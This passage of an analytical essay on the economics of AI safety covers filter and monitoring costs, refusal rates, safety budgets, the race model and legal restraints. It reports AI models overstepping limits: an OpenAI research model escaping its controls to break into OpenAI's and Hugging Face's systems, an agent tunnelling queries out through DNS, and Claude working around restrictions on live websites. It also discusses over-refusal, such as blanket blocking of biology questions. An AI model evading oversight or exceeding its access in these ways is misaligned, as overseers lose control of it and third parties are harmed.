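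Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that filters against biological weapons are close to 5 per cent of total inference costs for some models, a figure between these extremes, and that they cut into Anthropic's margins. He worries that competitors could lower their costs by removing such filters. At a 50 per cent gross margin, removing filters that make up 5 per cent of costs would add about 2.5 percentage points to the margin, and removing filters that make up 1 per cent would add about half a point. Cheaper checks therefore give companies less reason to remove them, though the savings from removing them aren't trivial for a large company. Five per cent of Anthropic's $2.4 billion cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 would be $120 million.

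### The cost of a wrongful refusal

An early version of Anthropic's filters refused about 44 per cent of traffic, which would have ruined the product however little the filters cost to run. The latest version refuses 0.05 per cent. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. The 0.38 per cent came from different filters and a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. In the 2026 comparison above, the older design refused 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop about a third.

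How much margin a refusal loses depends on how the customer pays. A business that pays by the token pays nothing for an answer it doesn't get. A subscriber pays the same fee either way, so a refusal saves the company about a cent of computing unless the subscriber leaves. If one wrongful refusal in 1,000 makes someone cancel a subscription worth $400, the average wrongful refusal costs the company 40 cents. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, that comes to 0.02 cents per answer, about twice what Wren spends on selective review.

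Refusals also fall mostly on a few people. The probe chosen by Kramár and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short requests but 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about computer security. An assistant with a low average refusal rate can therefore still be of little use to a security engineer.

Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public line of models, shows how large this cost can get. At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and switched them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut these switches by about 85 per cent, but Fable still isn't usable for professional biology research. Tech Jacks Solutions reported early Anthropic data in which fewer than 5 per cent of sessions included a switch. A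 session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, if a filter blocks a request before any output, the company charges for it in some categories, including biology, but not in others. If the filter stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the tokens up to that point. The customer also pays for the replacement answer at the weaker model's rate, but Anthropic gives a credit because that model has no stored results from the conversation. If processing a token costs a quarter of the illustrative price of writing one, processing 100,000 tokens from scratch costs nearly 5 cents, which is more than many answers cost.

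### Delay and long agent tasks

Automatic filters add little delay to a chat. In one test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a series of increasingly thorough filters took 59 milliseconds, or 75 when more text went to the last stage. By comparison, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. OpenAI runs some slower checks alongside the answer instead of before it. This avoids the wait, but the user may see part of a reply before the check finishes.

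Agents can lose much more time. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. In July 2026, it described a monitor for long tasks that pauses the session until the user has looked at it. A false alarm at midnight can therefore stop work for the whole night, and the company's computing bill doesn't include that lost time.

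Monitoring an agent also costs more the sooner it has to catch a problem. The agent described earlier adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each of 50 steps. A monitor that reads the record once at the end processes 50,000 tokens, but too late to prevent any damage. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every tenth step processes 150,000 tokens, and one that rereads it after every step processes 1,275,000, as many as the agent itself. Storing earlier results avoids most of the repeated processing, as it does for the agent.

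Much of this monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they get more capable. Companies would then need more checks, or more expensive ones, to get the same protection. The overhead on agent work could therefore rise even while each check gets cheaper.

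## Judging whether safety work is being cut

Most safety work happens before anyone asks an assistant a question. Researchers study how to make a model honest, testers try to make it misbehave, and engineers build closed environments to train it in. Little of this work affects the cost of an answer, and few customers would notice for months if a company did less of it. Managers can therefore cut it easily, and outsiders struggle to prove that it has been cut.

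### What to count

| Measure | What might reveal a cut | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | The team shrinks while the company grows | People change teams and keep doing the same work, or models take it over |
| Safety's share of research computing | The share falls | It also falls when other training booms, and rises when other training stops |
| Testing time before release | Testers get days instead of months | Automated tests can do in an hour what used to take weeks |
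| Published safety reports | A report comes late or never | A long report doesn't show that anyone acted on the results |
| Release delays | The company releases on schedule despite a bad result | A company short of chips can call its delay a safety measure |

Suppose Wren spends $20,000 of its $400,000 monthly research budget on safety, and a year later spends $36,000 of $1.2 million. Its safety budget has grown by 80 per cent, but safety's share of research spending has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent. Wren could accurately cite the growth, and a critic the falling share. The share matters more if bigger models need more testing than if the same tests work on models of any size.

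A pause in other training also distorts safety's share of research computing. If safety uses 5 of every 100 units and the company stops 40 units of other training, safety's share rises to 8.3 per cent without any extra safety work.

Staff counts are becoming a less useful measure of safety work because models now do some of it. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A smaller team might therefore get more done, but an hour of a model's safety work is a doubtful substitute for an hour of a person's. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that misaligned models could undermine this research, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives.

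Testing time has a similar problem. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 automated attempts have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and a computer can run them overnight. But automated tests check for problems that somebody thought of in advance, and a person with two months to explore may find others.

A company can also count the same work as either safety or product development. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Comparing a company with its own past is therefore much more reliable than comparing it with other companies, but only if its definition of safety has not changed.

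### What the accounts leave out

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have no line for safety, and no published breakdown of Anthropic's prospectus lists it separately. Companies probably record filters under cost of revenue, alignment research and testing under research and development, and policy staff under administration. A company could halve its spending on any of these without a visible change in its accounts.

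The prospectus also doesn't estimate how much safety costs investors. Anthropic has a duty to balance their interests against other people's, which in effect warns them that it may give up some profit. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety" in order to sound like a normal company. That could be a matter of presentation, but shareholders still have no figure to hold the company to if they think it is giving up too much profit for safety, or too little.

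Outside estimates of staffing are old and rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI and that about 16 remained. This was one person's count, and it left out people working on more ordinary kinds of safety.

OpenAI's statement about monitoring allows a rough estimate of what it spends on computing for that work. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent between $12.1 billion and $15.2 billion on everything except serving users. If 60 per cent of the midpoint went on research computing, that is about $8 billion. If the inference that OpenAI monitors makes up 40 per cent of research computing, the 20 per cent monitoring overhead comes to 8 per cent of research computing, or about $650 million a quarter. If that inference makes up only 20 per cent, monitoring costs about $320 million.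 The 40 and 20 per cent shares are guesses, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Still, it suggests that monitoring alone has become a large expense at OpenAI, though it doesn't show whether the company has cut other safety work.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of independent experts grades AI companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first of nine companies with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

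These scores barely moved from the December 2025 edition, which gave the top three 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. OpenAI's letter grade fell from C+ to C because of a change of 0.03, which is too small to be meaningful. The Index's panel grades companies on what they publish and what they tell the institute, not on what they spend. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the previous edition. A company that does good work without disclosing it will score badly, and a company could cut its research budget by a third without lowering its score.

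The reviewers' comments are more useful here than the scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Weaker promises don't establish that the companies do less in practice. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training only weeks after the Index came out.

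### The promise of 20 per cent

A safety budget is easiest to judge when the company has promised a specific amount. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of its computing fell sharply, because the promise covered only a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023. If it had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If its research now uses 1,000 units a year, 5 units is only 0.5% of that.

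OpenAI reportedly didn't keep the promise even on those terms. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20 per cent, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His half-dozen sources added that nobody had settled how to calculate the share or when the team would get it. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after ten months, which makes it hard to argue that most of the computing was still to come. Leike resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

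OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. It gave similar explanations when it closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The closures alone are weak evidence of a cut, because reorganisation can be sensible. People who work beside the engineers training a model may have more influence than a separate group. However, reorganisation also removes the only headcount that outsiders could follow. The refused requests for chips are good evidence that safety work was cut.

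Low margins don't explain those refusals well. When chips are scarce, a safety team's work competes with training the next model and serving paying customers, so the team can be denied chips even at a company with an 80 per cent margin on every answer.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3.

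OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can make some testing more efficient, but the GPT-4 tester described a discovery that took a person two months, and automated tests can't be relied on to replace that work. The reported reason for the hurry was competition. Nobody in the article suggested that OpenAI was trying to save the testers' wages, which would be trivial next to its computing bill.

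OpenAI wrote a related exception into its rules in the same month. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would still keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, so they could release a system early against the group's advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

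### Two resignations

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that he warned of human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

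Robinson's criticism deserves more weight as evidence about testing, because his job let him see what the company knew before each release. But someone can reasonably resign from a company whose safety budget is growing, if the dangers are growing faster. Neither man's reported complaint includes a budget, a number of staff or a cancelled test. The same is true of the wider quarrel between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, described in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). These disputes show that well-informed people think the companies do too little about safety, which is a serious charge but a different one from saying that they are cutting safety work.

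### Pauses and new reviews

Most of the evidence against a general cut comes from 2026, and much of it followed a bad accident. In July, one of OpenAI's research models got around its controls during a cybersecurity test and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.

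In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and said the new security had caused "great cost and delays". Until then, its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. So OpenAI was spending more on monitoring, but it had come to regard its earlier level of monitoring as too low.

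A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) attributes it to an agent that, while working on a search task, had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If OpenAI classed this as a top-priority alert, its staff missed their 30-minute limit.

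OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Its November document *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, though the company treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

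These measures are harder to fake than a published report, because they take up engineers' time and leave expensive chips idle. But OpenAI set these rules itself and can relax them as quickly as it introduced them.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might call for one. Two months later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a real constraint and probably makes some tests less realistic, but it came after Anthropic had argued that it didn't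 need to pause, and it costs far less than stopping training.

### What a pause costs

OpenAI hasn't published a figure for what either pause cost. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote only that the September pause came at a real competitive cost. A rough estimate is possible.

OpenAI spends $8 billion a quarter on research computing, or about $88 million a day. If half of that was for its most capable models, an 11-day pause affected about $480 million of computing. Suppose also that the next model would have added revenue at a rate of $12.5 billion a year, the amount OpenAI had hoped to add by the end of November, and that the gross margin is 43 per cent, as in 2025.

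| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the paused chips left idle | none | half | all |
| Cost of idle chips | $0 | $240 million | $480 million |
| Delay to the next model | 3 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| Gross profit lost through the delay | $45 million | $160 million | $160 million |
| Customers who leave for a year | none | none | 1 per cent of revenue, $215 million |
| Total | $45 million | $400 million | $855 million |

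The middle estimate is about 3 per cent of what OpenAI spent that quarter on everything except serving its models. That is a lot to spend on appearances, but a company that size can afford it several times a year.

The low estimate is worth taking seriously because OpenAI was short of chips in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, in the same week that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff. If OpenAI could move research chips to customers, a pause might have cost it little or even earned money. But the pause began on the day an agent got out, so the shortage isn't needed to explain its timing. The shortage is a more plausible explanation for the general talk of slowing down than for this pause.

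### The race model

The usual theoretical reason to expect cuts to safety work is a race between developers, not their margins. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster, in which every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

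Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s* to the team, so it gains *d* × *e* × *s*/μ. The price is a slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins, which costs *d*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

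s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each chooses a safety of 0.5. With five teams, each chooses 0.2.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader can take some precautions and still win, but if it takes too many, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer. The second team will do this only if it prefers winning at that lower level of safety to letting the leader win. The leader's best level of safety is Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead. A leader with a small lead over a rival it hates therefore takes almost no precautions. The table shows the average chance of disaster under the two formulas when μ = 1.

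| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the danger. More surprisingly, showing competitors exactly how close they are also raises it, unless an enforceable agreement follows. In November OpenAI published its record of perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, to help rivals agree on limits. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't name an outside verifier. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that each company measures the score on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable.

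### When customers pay for reliability

A company that sells to businesses benefits from safety, because a bank won't buy an agent that deletes its records. This benefit is missing from the race model, in which safety only slows a team down. Rolfes's figures, in which a failed office task costs the customer far more than the tokens, suggest the benefit can be substantial.

Suppose the model is adjusted so that sales to careful customers offset half of what safety subtracts from a team's score, making the score *c* − 0.5*s*. Cutting safety then gains a team only half as much, and the equilibrium level of safety doubles. With full enmity, two teams choose complete safety instead of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.4 instead of 0.2. Demand for reliability can therefore offset much of the effect of racing, especially when there are few competitors.

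Customers pay for the safety they can see. They will notice if an agent leaks a file, but probably won't notice whether the seller spent two months or two days looking for unknown dangers. They have even less reason to pay one company to prevent a catastrophe that would harm its rivals' customers just as much. Both of OpenAI's 2026 escapes happened in internal research, where no customer was using the model. I expect business demand to protect spending on filters, reliability tests and security fairly well, and spending on long-term alignment research much less.

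The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Companies now release AI models every few weeks and several make money at once, so a short delay usually loses a company some sales rather than the whole market, which weakens the incentive to cut safety work. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If its managers believe that, they may act as though there were one decisive race.

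Companies' statements partly fit the race model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own either. An agreement among all the companies would remove that objection, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* casts doubt on whether OpenAI can easily get one.

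### Who could stop a cut

Several laws and company rules restrain managers, but most of them don't concern money.

| Restraint | What it does | Does it protect spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Makes directors balance profit against other interests | It permits spending but sets no minimum |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects a majority of the board | Indirectly, if its directors object to a cut |
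| Anthropic's founders' votes | Give the founders 50.1 per cent of votes on most shareholder matters | Against outside shareholders, but not against the founders |
| California's SB 53 | Requires a published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires a published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No, mainly disclosure |
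| Illinois's SB 315 | Adds yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, but it checks what companies disclose |
| White House commitments | Six companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Some, but with no published minimum, and they are voluntary |

Public benefit status is a weak safeguard against cuts to safety work. In *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the company's duty to balance profit against other interests, so the people whom a dangerous model might hurt can't use that duty to demand more testing.

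The founders' votes matter more in practice. They belong to a single share with no financial rights, held by a company that the seven co-founders control. An outside investor who wanted to cut safety spending could almost never win a vote. The founders could still cut it themselves, and according to Mowshowitz they can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, with no special focus on AI safety. Shareholders who dislike the company's spending can also sell, and if that lowered the share price, the company would find it harder to pay staff in shares or raise money for chips.

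The state laws mostly make cuts to safety work easier to discover. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and note that legislators increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. Such a law is therefore only as demanding as the framework the company writes. California requires companies to follow what they publish, so the state could enforce a company's promise to reserve a fixed share of its computing for safety until the company changed it. But companies have no obvious reason to make such a promise after OpenAI's experience with its 20 per cent pledge.

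Penalties are also small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes. Cancelling the September pause would have saved $400 million, enough to cover 400 such fines. A company would probably worry more about the reputational damage from an official finding.

The White House commitments come closest to requiring spending, since safety teams and auditors cost money. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Until then, a company could comply with a team of any size, and the companies involved already employ safety staff. The auditors could be more useful than the teams if they reported the two figures outsiders lack most: how much computing power safety work got each quarter and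 how long testers had with the final version of each model.

### Thin margins or a race

Margin pressure and competition to release first would lead managers to cut different safety measures. A company trying to spend less on each answer would remove filters, send fewer cases to human reviewers and leave expensive monitoring off its cheap plans. A company trying to release first would shorten tests and avoid pauses, and might spend more money to save time.

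Thin margins can make delay cheaper. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month. A week's delay would cost about $196 million in gross profit at an 85 per cent margin, but only $46 million at 20 per cent. If profit on answers were the main consideration, the companies with the highest margins would hurry the most.

Most of the known cases of safety work being cut look like the result of races to release models or competition for scarce chips. The shorter tests in 2025 saved weeks but very little money. The clause in OpenAI's framework refers to a rival's release and doesn't mention cost. Anthropic gave up paid use by blocking biology questions on Fable 5 to avoid a delay, which would be a strange choice for a company worried mainly about its margin. OpenAI accepted a 20 per cent overhead on its internal monitoring while it was losing billions of dollars a quarter.

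OpenAI's removal of ChatGPT's router in December 2025 comes closest to a safety cut that saved money on each answer, but the evidence suggests that OpenAI removed it more because use was falling than to reduce costs.

Testing whether thin margins lead to cuts in safety work would require a company whose margin changed while its competitive position stayed the same. Anthropic's third quarter came close, since its computing costs rose faster than its revenue. If thin margins lead to cuts, Anthropic should have reduced the checks on Claude's cheaper plans in the following months. But it also lost ground to OpenAI that quarter, so an outsider would have to look at which checks it reduced. Fewer filters on old models would suggest that it needed to save money, whereas it might shorten tests of its next model to catch up.
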